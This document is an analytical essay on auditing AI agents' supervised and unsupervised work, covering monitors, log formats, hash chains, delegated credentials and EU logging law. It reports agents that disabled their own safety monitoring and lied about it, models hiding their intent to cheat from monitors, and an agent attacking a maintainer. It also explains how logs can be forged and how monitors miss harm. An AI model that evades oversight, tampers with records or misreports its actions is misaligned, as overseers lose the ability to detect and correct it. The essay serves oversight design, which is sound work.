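The reviewers would then have missed about seven real errors. This estimate holds only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. Testers can easily plant a misspelt variable or a total that doesn't add up, but an agent's decision to drop incomplete records is much harder to imitate, because every later number in the report has to be consistent with it. A test that uses only easy errors will overstate how well the reviewers perform. Testers can reduce this problem by basing the planted errors on real ones that reviewers missed in the past.

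Testing reviewers with planted errors may also change how well they review. A reviewer who keeps finding planted errors has a reason to stay alert, and may do better than a colleague who has seen nothing wrong for a month. This is a benefit if the tests continue, but the result of a short trial may not last. Testers should also record false alarms, since a suspicious reviewer can catch more errors by rejecting more work, including good work.

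The tester must remove every planted error before the work takes effect, so the tester cannot plant them in actions that an agent carries out immediately. It is fairer to tell reviewers that such tests happen, without saying when. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missing a planted error should lead to a break, a change of task or retraining. Punishing reviewers based on the results would give them a reason to hunt for the planted errors instead of reading the work.

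The operator can test the agent in a similar way by asking it to summarise a file that someone has deliberately deleted. If the agent invents a summary instead of admitting that it can't provide one, its reports need closer checking.

### Automated monitors

*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) describes AI monitors as the main oversight of the agents that AI companies use internally.

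In September 2026, Anthropic made oversight of its own agents one of three measures of AI development that it reports to the public. Anthropic says it measures its ability to oversee, and intervene in, the actions agents take on its systems. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, connects the measure to delegation, since people give work to agents that may pass dozens of tasks to subagents. Anthropic plans to admit outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would also verify safety practices and report incidents. Their access matters because a company that reports on its own monitors has an interest in the result.

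Judging such a measure requires knowing the monitor's coverage, which is the share of actions it reads, and when it reads them. A monitor that reads an action before it takes effect can prevent harm, while one that reads it an hour later can only limit the damage or help explain it. The share of actions blocked is the easiest figure to misread, because it doesn't show how many harmful actions the monitor missed. Suppose agents take a million actions, and a monitor reads 99% of them and blocks 990, of which 900 were harmful. If 1,100 of the actions it read were harmful, it caught 82% of them, but if 9,000 were harmful, it caught only 10%, even though the share blocked is the same. Neither catch rate covers the 10,000 actions that the monitor never read.

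monika_j and Hobbhahn distinguish three claims: that monitors cover every internal use of agents, that they would detect an agent that had gone rogue, and that the monitors themselves deserve trust. The third distinction is especially important because developers often build monitors from their own internal models. monika_j and Hobbhahn want independent evaluators to test such claims from inside the company, and have announced a first pilot with OpenAI.

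Chan and colleagues propose a test that resembles planting errors. Testers instruct an AI to sabotage research in an isolated copy of the company's systems, then report the percentage of its attempts that the oversight systems detect. The result may not carry over fully to real work, where an agent might misbehave in ways the testers didn't think of.

A monitor's catch rate may not carry over to the next model either. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report on the UK AI Security Institute's pre-release tests of leading models. They call an agent monitorable to the extent that someone can catch it doing something undesirable. Many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. A company should therefore measure its monitor's catch rate again for each new model.

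### Should monitored time count as supervised?

There is a serious case for counting an automated monitor as supervision, because it can read every action at any hour and may prevent far more harm than a person would. Suppose a monitor reads everything and stops 70% of dangerous actions. A person who follows 5% of the work and catches 90% of the dangerous actions they see stops only 4.5% of the total. The monitor is the better choice for someone who cares only about preventing damage.

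But the monitor's catch rate applies only to the errors it looks for, which may not include mistakes in the research itself. The monitor may also miss the same errors the agent does if one company built both from similar models. And if monitored time counted as supervised, a company could cut its unwatched share to zero by switching on even a poor monitor, and the figure would no longer show how much of the work any person knew about.

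The unwatched share should therefore still count only human attention. The monitor's coverage should be reported separately, along with the monitor's catch rate in its latest test, the kinds of error the test included, and the number of warnings a person dealt with before the action took effect. A warning that reached the sleeping researcher's inbox at 02:00 would not count towards that number.

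## What a log must record to show who supervised what

Calculating the share of an agent's work that nobody watched or reviewed, or checking a company's published figure, requires a log recorded while the agent worked. The log must show which agent acted, for whom, with what permission, and what changed as a result. It must also show which human saw the action, and when. The leading coding agents can now record most of what they do, but they record much less about what humans looked at.

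### The fields of one entry

Suppose one of the overnight researcher's subagents dropped the incomplete records at 23:40. A useful log entry records when the action started and ended, because the unwatched share depends on durations. It also identifies the run, the agent, the earlier event that led to the action, and the exact model version that replied, which can differ from the model name the operator requested.

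Each log entry needs to record the action and its inputs. "Ran a script" is too vague, so the log should contain the script or point to a saved copy. The entry should also record the result, including what changed, such as 212 rows removed from a particular file. Finally, it should record the permission rule that allowed the action, such as "may edit files in the project folder", and any human decision about the action.

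Two formats cover much of this list. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for recording what software does. Its basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation, and linked spans form a trace. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define spans for invoking an agent, running a workflow and executing a tool. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved these conventions to their own repository in June 2026, where they still had "Development" status and no official release on 21 August.

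The other format, *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), is one person's proposal, with twelve compulsory fields and a longer list of optional ones. The latest version, from 19 August 2026, is an Internet-Draft, a working document that expires after six months. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, lists the proposal as an individual submission and has not endorsed it.

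| What the reader needs | OpenTelemetry conventions | Agent Audit Trail draft |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Start and end of each span | Time of each record; duration optional |
| Run and parent | Conversation identifier and parent span | Session identifier and previous record |
| Agent | Identifier, name and version, where available | Identifier and version, compulsory |
| Model | Model requested and model that replied | Optional |
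| Action and inputs | Tool name; inputs optional | Tool name; fingerprint of the inputs |
| Result | Output optional; type of error | Outcome; fingerprint of the output |
| Permission rule | No field | Optional |
| Human decision | No field | Optional, for overrides and requests passed to a person |
| When a person saw the request and what they opened | No field | No field |

The OpenTelemetry column follows the list of fields in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, which the project now maintains in the separate repository.

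Both formats limit what content they record, because prompts and files often contain private information. Anthropic's tracing for Claude Code hides prompts, tool inputs and tool outputs unless the operator chooses to include them. Even then, it records no output for a tool call that ends in an error. Sharif's draft forbids raw inputs and outputs altogether and replaces them with hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from the content. An auditor can use a hash to confirm that a saved script is the one the agent ran, but can't recover the script from it. Unless the operator kept a copy elsewhere, the log would show that the subagent ran something at 23:40, but not that it dropped any records.

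The most useful addition in Sharif's draft is a compulsory field showing whether the software wrote the record before, during or after the action. A permission recorded only after the action is weak evidence that anyone checked beforehand. For systems that EU law classes as high-risk, the draft therefore requires two records for actions such as sending a message, one of the decision to allow the action and one of its outcome.

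### Joining a subagent's work to the original request

Each entry records its own identifier and that of its parent, the event that caused it. A reader who finds the dropped records can trace them to the subagent's script, then to the main agent's decision to start that subagent, and then to the researcher's request at 22:00. The links also let the reader add the subagents' hours to the right run.

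According to Anthropic, each prompt in Claude Code's tracing starts a new tree of spans, and a subagent's spans sit beneath the tool call that started the subagent. Anthropic's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* describes a simpler method for the company's Cowork agent, in which all events that follow from one prompt share an identifier. A run can contain dozens of prompts, so the log also needs an identifier for the whole run.

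The word "parent" can mislead in Sharif's draft, because a record's parent is just the record before it. Following the links backwards therefore gives the order of events but not their causes. Agents working in parallel each need a separate session, and the record in which the main agent delegates the work has to refer to the new session. But the draft's delegation fields don't include one for this reference, so two operators could easily store it in different ways.

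*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) comes closer to what an auditor needs. In its sample records, an agent creates a calendar event at a user's request, then gives a subagent permission to send email until 10:30. Each record points to the one that prompted it, and all share a trace identifier. The record of the calendar event identifies both the agent that acted and the user it acted for, which ordinary trace identifiers don't do. This is also only a proposal, and the September 2026 revision, *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, is still an individual draft.

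### What the person saw

For each approval, a reader of the log needs to know whether a person answered the request at all, when the harness showed it, how long it stayed open, and what the person opened before answering. An entry that reads only "approved by user" leaves out most of this.

Operators can now often find out whether a person answered an approval request. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex sends these requests to the user by default, but the operator can send them to a reviewer agent instead or switch them off. The log therefore has to show whether a person or an agent reviewed each request. Codex gained a separate label for automated reviewers only in March 2026, with a change called *Log automated reviewer approval sources distinctly*, so counts of human approvals from older logs may include some automated ones.

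A log must also record the scope of each approval. A person may have approved one command or every similar command for the rest of the session, and in the second case may never see the later ones. OpenAI has a separate value for approvals that last a whole session. Anthropic distinguishes temporary from permanent approvals by a user, and both from decisions made by a setting or script.

Fewer logs record durations. Claude Code's tracing has a separate span for the time the agent waits for a permission decision. This wait can be much longer than the time the researcher spends reading the request. A request that appears at 23:00 and is answered at 06:00 has a seven-hour wait, even if the researcher read it for three seconds. Very short waits are more informative, because someone who approves a forty-line script within one second can't have read it.

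A log should also include requests that nobody answered, because an expired request is good evidence that no human made the decision. Auth0's *Closing the Audit Gap in Human-to-Agent Delegation* describes a system the company sells that sends a request to the user's phone. The system logs the start of the request and then whether the user approved it, refused it or let it expire.

To show whether an approver had read the details of a request, the harness would have to record whether they expanded the command, opened the changed file or looked only at the summary. During live supervision, it would have to record which agent's view was in front, since an open window can be hidden behind others. None of the formats above has fields for this, but an operator could add them to Sharif's format, because software that follows it should preserve fields it doesn't recognise.

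Such records are also a form of workplace surveillance, so a reasonable compromise is to record which items a person opened and for how long, but not keystrokes or screenshots.

Review after the run is harder to log because it often happens in other software, such as a spreadsheet or a code editor, where the harness does not record it. Either the other program has to save its entries under the same run identifier, or the reviewer has to write down what they checked.

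### A log of the overnight run

The log below is invented and condensed. A real one would have at least one line for each of the agent's 400 actions.

| Line | Time | Parent line | Who | What happened | Permission and human attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22:00 | None | Researcher | Starts the run; the main agent begins work | Agents may edit the project folder and start three subagents without asking |
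| 2 | 22:00–22:30 | 1 | Researcher | Follows the main agent live | Live view in front and scrolling |
| 3 | 22:12 | 1 | Main agent | Asks to install a statistics package | Researcher approves after four seconds; reads the summary, doesn't open the command |
| 4 | 23:00 | 1 | Main agent | Starts subagents B, C and D, which all finish at 01:00 | Allowed by line 1; no request shown |
| 5 | 23:40 | 4 | Subagent B | Drops 212 incomplete records and saves a cleaned file | Allowed by line 1; no request shown |
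| 6 | 02:10 | 1 | Main agent | Emails a colleague to ask what a column means | Automated monitor approves; no person sees it |
| 7 | 05:45–06:00 | 1 | Researcher | Follows the main agent live | Live view in front and scrolling |
| 8 | 06:00 | 1 | Main agent | Delivers a report with 30 findings and stops | None |
| 9 | 07:30–10:30 | 8 | Researcher | Reruns the calculations for 24 findings on the cleaned file | Opens 60 of the 400 action entries, including line 6 but not line 5 |
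| 10 | 10:40 | 8 | Researcher | Publishes the report under their own name | None |

Lines 2 and 7 show 45 minutes of live supervision in fourteen agent-hours, so the unwatched share is again about 95%.

A less detailed log of the same night would change the calculated unwatched share. If the software recorded only that the live view was open, and the researcher left it open until morning, all eight of the main agent's hours would count as watched and the unwatched share would fall to 6 ÷ 14, or 43%. If the log did not link the subagents to line 4, an auditor might miss their six hours and calculate 7.25 ÷ 8, or 91%.

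The researcher opened 60 of the 400 action entries before publishing, but one was the email in line 6, which the agent had already sent. That means the researcher checked 59 actions in time, and the unreviewed share is 341 ÷ 400, or about 85%. This doesn't count the approval in line 3 as a review, because the researcher never opened the command. Counting it would hardly change the result, but if all 400 actions had only approvals like this one, the unreviewed share would be 0% if they counted as reviews and 100% if they didn't.

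The unreviewed share of findings is again only 20%, but the researcher reran the calculations on the cleaned file, from which subagent B had already dropped the incomplete records. All 24 checks could therefore succeed without revealing the omission. If a finding counts as reviewed only when someone has checked it against the original data, the unreviewed share is 100%. A log that said only "24 findings checked" would not show this, or that the researcher could have discovered the problem by opening line 5.

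### When an agent uses a person's credentials

The log described so far comes from the researcher's own software. The services an agent uses, such as an email provider or a shared drive, also keep logs, but these often don't distinguish the agent's actions from the researcher's. To open the drive, the agent presents an access token, which is data the service accepts as proof of permission. If the token belongs to the researcher and the agent opens a file at 02:10 while the researcher is asleep, the drive's log records that the researcher opened it.

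Auth0 warns that such an entry looks like ordinary activity by the user. An investigator might blame the researcher for something the agent did, and a dishonest researcher could blame the agent for their own actions.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), a standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, calls this arrangement impersonation and contrasts it with delegation, in which the agent keeps its own identity. To get a delegated token, the agent sends an authorization server one token that represents the researcher and another that represents itself. The server checks both and can then issue a new token that names both the researcher and the agent. If the agent sends only the researcher's token, delegation isn't possible.

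In the new token, the "sub" (subject) field names the person and the "act" (actor) field names whoever is acting for them. When subagent B opens a file on the shared drive, the relevant part of its token might look like this:

```json
{
  "sub": "researcher@example.org",
  "act": {
    "sub": "subagent-b",
    "act": { "sub": "main-agent" }
  }
}
```

The outer "act" identifies the current actor, subagent B, and the inner "act" identifies the main agent, which held the permission before subagent B. The drive can now log that subagent B opened the file for the researcher.

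This works only if the authorization server issues a token with both names and the drive copies both into its log. Jones and colleagues also require services to ignore earlier actors, such as the main agent here, when deciding whether to grant access. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the standard has no common rules for preserving and checking the chain of names through several exchanges. If an agent on the researcher's laptop uses a login saved there, no exchange takes place and the drive receives only the researcher's identity.

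When several people share an agent, its log may not show who made each request. For example, when people call on Claude in a company's chat channels, it works under an identity that belongs to the whole organisation. Anthropic warns that the user fields in its telemetry then don't reliably identify the requester. An auditor can tell that Claude acted but needs another record to find out who asked it to.

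Even a perfect delegated token shows only that the researcher gave the agent permission, not that they knew about a particular use of the token.

### Agent identifiers

An operator needs an identifier for an agent to name it in a token or a log. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Chan, Ezell and colleagues proposed three ways to make agents' activity more visible: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. An identifier would show other people and services that they were dealing with an AI agent, and could also include details such as the agent's underlying system and who is responsible for the agent.

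A log needs an identifier more specific than a product name, because many people run Claude Code at the same time. In the overnight case, the identifier has to distinguish subagent B from subagents C and D, which use the same software and possibly the same model.

Companies have adopted part of this idea in their internal records. OpenTelemetry has fields for an agent's identifier, name and version. Sharif's draft requires an identifier and recommends keeping it the same when the agent restarts. The labels that coding agents leave on their public contributions to software projects serve a similar purpose, though users can remove them.

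Proposals for identifying agents to outside services are less advanced. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, observes that existing standards have no consistent way to mark what type of actor a token names. In the token above, only the word "subagent" suggests to the receiving service that an AI is involved, and the operator could have named the agent "server-16" instead. McGuinness proposes a common classification of actors, and Kuehlewind and Birkholz propose that an agent's credentials mark it as an AI. Both proposals are drafts.

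### Why model providers often can't join requests into runs

The company that provides the model can't easily measure long runs. The agent calls the model at every step, but the company receives these calls as separate requests. The model normally keeps no memory between them, so the harness sends the relevant history again each time. The provider knows which customer's account a request came from, but that customer may have thousands of users.

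The provider could try to match requests by their text, because each request from the main agent usually repeats much of the one before. This fails when a subagent starts with fresh instructions, or when the harness replaces a long history with a summary. If the harness summarized the history twice during the night, the provider would find three sequences of requests from the main agent and one from each subagent, so a single run of fourteen agent-hours would look like six shorter ones. If the operator also used another company's model for some of the work, neither provider would have all the requests.

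This is the problem that kept Anthropic from reliably linking API calls into sessions in its February study.

The obvious solution is for the harness to attach the same run identifier to every request. Claude Code can already do something close to this. According to Anthropic, when tracing is on and Claude Code connects directly to Anthropic, each request to the model carries a trace identifier that links the customer's records to Anthropic's. But tracing is off by default, and Claude Code doesn't send the identifier to other model providers. By default, it also omits the identifier when requests pass through a customer's own proxy server, because some of these servers reject unfamiliar information. Each prompt also starts a new trace, so a run with many prompts would still need its own identifier.

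Some operators will have good reasons not to share a run's identifier with other organisations. Kuehlewind and Birkholz warn that a shared identifier reveals that a piece of work exists and roughly how large it is, and that the accompanying chain of names can reveal who took part. They suggest replacing the chain at the organisation's boundary with a code that only the originating organisation can interpret. An auditor would then need that organisation's help to reconstruct the run. Without a shared identifier, providers will tend to count one long run as several short ones, and only the operator will be able to correct the figure.

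## How far a log can be trusted

Even if the overnight log has every field an auditor could want, the auditor still has to check separately whether the log is complete, whether anyone has altered it, and whether its entries are true, because a log can pass two of these tests and fail the third.

At 23:40, subagent B dropped 212 incomplete records. The log of that step could be unreliable in three ways. If the logging software had crashed a minute earlier, the log would have no entry for the deletion. If the researcher removed the entry the next morning, the log would have been complete overnight but altered since. If the subagent described the step as "removed 12 duplicates", the entry would be false even though nobody had changed it. Existing technology handles alteration well, gaps less well, and false entries hardly at all.

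### A hash chain with three entries

A hash chain links the entries of a log so that a later change to one of them shows. Sharif's draft builds its chain with SHA-256, a public formula that turns any text into a fingerprint of 64 characters. Changing one digit of the text produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody has published a way to write two texts with the same one. Each entry carries the fingerprint of the entry before it:

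fingerprint carried by entry n = SHA-256(the whole of entry n − 1)

Here are three entries for subagent B, with invented fingerprints shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Time | Event | Fingerprint it carries | Its own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23:05 | Opens the original data | None | 7c1e |
| 2 | 23:40 | Drops 212 incomplete records | 7c1e | a94b |
| 3 | 01:00 | Reports to the main agent and stops | a94b | 03d8 |

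The software calculates a fingerprint, 7c1e, from entry 1 and writes it into entry 2. It then calculates a second fingerprint, a94b, from all of entry 2, including 7c1e, and writes that into entry 3. The fingerprint of entry 3 therefore depends on all three entries.

If someone later changes "212" to "12" in entry 2, an auditor who recalculates that entry's fingerprint will get a different value, say 5f20. Entry 3 still carries the original fingerprint, a94b, so the auditor can see that the chain breaks between entries 2 and 3.

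A careful forger would repair the chain by writing 5f20 into entry 3. That changes entry 3's fingerprint from 03d8 to, say, c6b7, but there is no entry 4 holding the old fingerprint, so the chain passes the check again. In a log of 400 entries, the forger would have to recalculate every fingerprint after the change. The formula involves no secret, so a computer could do this in a fraction of a second. A hash chain stored only on the researcher's laptop is therefore weak evidence that the researcher hasn't altered the log.

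Someone else can detect the forgery if they hold a copy of 03d8. At 01:00 the software could send those characters to a colleague, or to a timestamping service that signs them together with the time. The repaired chain ends in c6b7, which doesn't match the copy. The copy also reveals whether someone has cut entries off the end of the log. The chain alone wouldn't show this, because entries 1 and 2 form a valid chain by themselves.

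The software has to send these copies often. If it sends one only when the run ends at 06:00, anyone with access can rewrite the whole night's log unnoticed at 05:59. If it sends one every ten minutes, they can rewrite at most the last ten minutes.

The recorder can also add a digital signature to each entry using a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A forger can recalculate the fingerprints but can't sign the new entries without the private key. In Sharif's basic procedure, however, the agent signs with its own key, so an agent that rewrote its log could also sign the new version.

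Kuehlewind and Birkholz combine two further protections in their draft architecture of May 2026. One is a transparency log, an outside register that only accepts additions and issues a receipt for each record. An auditor can use the receipt to show that the record existed in that form when the operator registered it. The other is attestation, evidence about the software and settings in place when the recorder wrote the entry. Attestation makes it harder to replace the real recorder with a doctored one.

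### What an intact chain can hide

If the recorder never wrote entry 2, entry 3 would carry the fingerprint of entry 1 and the chain would show no break. Sharif's draft forbids gaps and requires a special entry after a crash, but an auditor can't tell from the chain whether these rules were followed. An operator can make crashes easier to spot by having the recorder write an entry every minute, even when nothing happens, but this wouldn't reveal the omission of a single action.

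The published record can also leave out whole runs. Suppose a researcher runs the same analysis on five nights, gets five different answers, and publishes only the most striking one, with its log. That log may be complete, unaltered and true, and still mislead a reader who doesn't know about the other four runs. The remedy is to register each run with an outsider when it starts, before anyone knows the result, as medical researchers do with clinical trials.

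False entries are even harder to detect, because a hash chain preserves them just as well as true ones. The recorded time may also be wrong. Sharif's checks confirm that times never run backwards, but a clock three hours slow still passes. An outside timestamp proves that an entry existed by a certain moment, but the event described in the entry could have happened hours earlier or not at all.

### Who makes the record

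How far an auditor can trust a log entry depends on what recorded it. The agent can write its own log, the harness can record the agent's actions while carrying them out, or a service such as the email provider or shared drive can record what it receives.

| Recorder | Records well | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Its plans and stated reasons | Whatever it omits or misdescribes |
| Harness | Tool calls, permissions and human approvals | What a script does once it is running |
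| Service the agent acts on | What changed on that service | The purpose of the action, and whether a person approved it |

The harness is usually the best single recorder, but it records less than it appears to. If the agent starts a script that sends fifty emails, the harness may record only the action of starting the script, while the email provider would record all fifty emails, perhaps under the researcher's name if the agent used the researcher's credentials.

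Sharif's draft allows agents to record themselves when their identity has had little or no outside verification. In other cases, it recommends a separate component, such as a gateway that all the agent's traffic passes through, and says this component "has no incentive to omit or alter records". That is too optimistic, because even if the gateway is outside the agent's control, the operator who runs it could have a strong incentive to delete an embarrassing entry.

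Kuehlewind and Birkholz divide the record-keeping among more parties. The user's software records requests and approvals, the agent's side records decisions and delegation, and each service records the request "as observed at the boundary, not as reported by the Agent". Shared identifiers let an auditor compare the three sets of records. The auditor doesn't need to trust the agent at all, and needs to trust the store that holds the records only partly, because the services' records can confirm or contradict it.

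### Why comparing records exposes gaps

Suppose the harness log contains one email at 02:10, and the provider's log contains that email and another at 02:14. Only by comparing the two logs can the auditor tell that one is wrong or incomplete, and then investigate what happened at 02:14. A script may have sent the second email, or the researcher may have been awake after all.

Comparing two logs can give an estimate of what is missing from both. If the harness recorded 90 changes to files on the shared drive, the drive recorded 80, and 72 appear in both logs, then together they contain 98 different changes.

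estimated total = harness entries × drive entries ÷ entries in both = 90 × 80 ÷ 72 = 100

So about two changes are missing from both logs. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch. The estimate assumes that a change missing from one log is no more likely than any other to be missing from the other log. If an agent found a way to change files without either log recording it, that assumption would be wrong and the true number would be higher than the estimate.

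SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers and rebuilt the deleted pages from its edit history. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, in which its agents had written to outside websites. OpenAI's own logs may have been complete, but the public learned of the posts from a record someone else kept.

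Most internal work leaves no such record outside the company. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* warns that its list can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to report or catch. An investigator can learn more by working inside the company. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report on a total of six days on OpenAI's premises after its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. They write that, apart from the redactions they note, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. Such access is much better than relying on a company's summary, but it requires the company's permission.

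Kuehlewind and Birkholz concede that their architecture fails if a service refuses to record what happened, or if the operators of all the parts collude. A company that runs the agent, the harness, the servers and the store could follow the architecture and still give outsiders no independent record.

### Who may write to the log

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one agent then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

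An agent may need to add entries to the log of its own work, for instance to explain a choice, but it should not be able to edit or delete entries, or to alter or switch off the recorder. If a harness saves the log in the researcher's own folder and the agent can run any command the researcher can, the agent can edit or delete the log. It is safer to send each entry immediately to another machine, where neither the agent nor the researcher has permission to remove anything. Any change to the recorder's settings needs a person's approval and its own log entry, and someone should get an alert if the entries stop.

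Auditors have good reason to ask an agent whether it tampered with a log, since it may admit doing so, but they should give a denial almost no weight because it could be false.

### A model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but the reasoning they write may not be why they acted. Suppose subagent B wrote at 23:39 that it would drop the incomplete records because the planned statistical method couldn't handle missing values. The text proves that the model produced those words, but not that it dropped the records for that reason.

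The words a model writes influence what it does next, so they are useful evidence. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) found that a monitor caught far more cheating on coding tasks when it could read the agent's reasoning as well as its actions. But other influences inside the model needn't appear in the text, and training usually rewards a good result whether or not the reasoning describes how the model reached it. When Baker and colleagues also penalised the agent in training for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it learned to leave the intention out and often went on cheating.

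*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models fail to mention something that influenced their answer. The models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to an answer. When the hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Newer models have replaced both, so the percentages may no longer hold. The UK AI Security Institute's more recent tests of monitorability are no more reassuring.

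An auditor can test a stated reason the same way. If the harness saved the subagent's state at 23:39, the auditor can restart the subagent from there 20 times, giving it a statistical method that can handle missing values. If it still drops the records in 18 of the 20 runs, the missing values were probably not the reason, or at least not a necessary one.

Without such a test, suspicious reasoning is a good reason to investigate, but innocent-looking reasoning doesn't prove that the agent did nothing wrong. The log may also omit the reasoning text. Under Sharif's draft, it stores only a fingerprint of the text, and some companies give customers a summary instead of the original.

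### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires logging for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These are either systems used in areas listed in Annex III, such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, or, under Annex I, AI in products that already have to meet EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current wording of the three main provisions:

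- Article 12 requires that the system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime. The events must be relevant to spotting risks and major modifications, and to monitoring the system in use.
- Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
- Article 26(6) puts the same duty on the deployer, the person or organisation that uses the system professionally.

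Both retention periods must suit the system's purpose, so the six-month minimum may be too short. Other EU or national law, especially on data protection, can change that minimum. A competent authority can also ask a provider for the logs.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start for Annex III systems in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), this amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. Sharif's draft, dated three weeks later, still gives the August 2026 date.

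A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. For agents, the exemption could depend largely on whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change.

The overnight run would probably fall outside these rules, since analysing a dataset for a report is not in itself a high-risk use. An employer who adapted the same agent to screen job applicants would take on the provider's duties under Article 25, which applies to anyone who gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose. Splitting the work among subagents wouldn't avoid the high-risk classification, since Gowling WLG, a law firm, reads the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) as requiring a multi-agent system to be assessed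 as a whole. Another firm, Arthur Cox, notes that adding a human doesn't remove the classification either.

Even where Article 12 applies, an operator could comply with its wording and still have a log that an auditor can't trust. The Article doesn't mention having an independent party record the log or protecting it from alteration. It also specifies minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as images of their faces. Those logs must include when each use started and ended, and who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the Article doesn't expressly require any record of human attention.

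*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are insufficient for high-risk work shared between people and AI, because many serious failures come from breakdowns in delegation and oversight. This account of what goes wrong is persuasive. It is less certain that Article 12 requires more than the usual logs, though an approval that nobody read could well count as an event relevant to monitoring. Technical standards may settle some of this, but *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that neither the international standard on AI logging nor its European counterpart was final.

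### How long to keep a log, and whose privacy it costs

A log detailed enough to settle a dispute also contains a lot of personal information. The overnight log records when the researcher worked and how long they looked at each request. It includes a colleague's email address and possibly details about the people described in the dataset. Data protection law still applies under the AI Act, and employers have to tell workers before using a high-risk system at work.

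Deleting everything after six months would protect these people, but errors in published work often surface later. If the researcher publishes in January and a reader questions the result in September, the log entry that explains it may be gone. Sharif recommends keeping logs for twelve months for high-risk systems, which would be enough here but not for a question raised two years later.

Replacing content with fingerprints protects the privacy of long documents, but short, predictable data can still be guessed. A modern graphics card can fingerprint all ten billion ten-digit phone numbers in seconds and look for a match. Sharif's draft therefore overstates the protection when it says that nobody can recover the original data from a fingerprint. The recorder can prevent such guessing by adding a long random code to the data before fingerprinting it, and storing the code separately.

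Deletion also conflicts with the hash chain, because removing an entry looks like tampering. Sharif's solution is to replace the entry with a "tombstone" that gives the reason for deletion and keeps the original fingerprint, so the next entry still has something to match. However, an operator could use a tombstone to hide an inconvenient entry and cite privacy as the reason. Someone other than the operator or the named person should therefore approve deletions.

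It is better to keep personal content out of the chain from the start. Kuehlewind and Birkholz suggest registering only a fingerprint and holding the content elsewhere, or encrypting it so that only a chosen auditor can read it. The operator can then delete a person's data, along with the random code, without breaking the chain. Each receipt still reveals that something happened at a particular time, so a night of receipts would show when the researcher's agents were working. Sending one fingerprint an hour instead of one per action hides most of this, but gives a forger an hour to alter the log instead of a few seconds.

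Some parts of the log should also be kept longer than others. The script that dropped the 212 records contains little personal information and may be needed for as long as people rely on the report. The record of how many seconds the researcher spent on each approval is much more intrusive, and the operator could delete it after a few months and keep only the totals, such as 45 minutes of live supervision in fourteen agent-hours. Nobody could then recalculate the unwatched share, so an independent person should check the totals before the operator deletes the details.

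## Cases in which agents' work was published with little or no review

The overnight researcher publishes under their own name, so readers of the report know whom to ask about the missing records. In real cases, this is often less clear. An agent may publish under an invented name or write to strangers on behalf of a project, and a fraudster may use AI to write as a real person who knows nothing about it. Anyone investigating afterwards has to rely on whatever records exist, and only one of the operators below had made a detailed log public.

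### The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. In February 2026, an AI agent using a GitHub account named MJ Rathbun proposed a small code change to the project. The agent ran on OpenClaw, whose users are fond of crabs and lobsters, and the name was probably a joke. A reader of Shambaugh's blog traced the account's profile picture to Mary Jane Rathbun, a zoologist who studied crustaceans and died in 1943.

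The change replaced one function with a faster equivalent in three files. According to the agent's own account, Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), this cut the time for one operation by 36%, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. The change addressed a task that the project had labelled "Good first issue" (Willison, 2026). Shambaugh closed the request because the task was meant for human contributors. Matplotlib also requires any new code to have a person who can show that they understand it, according to his first account, The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

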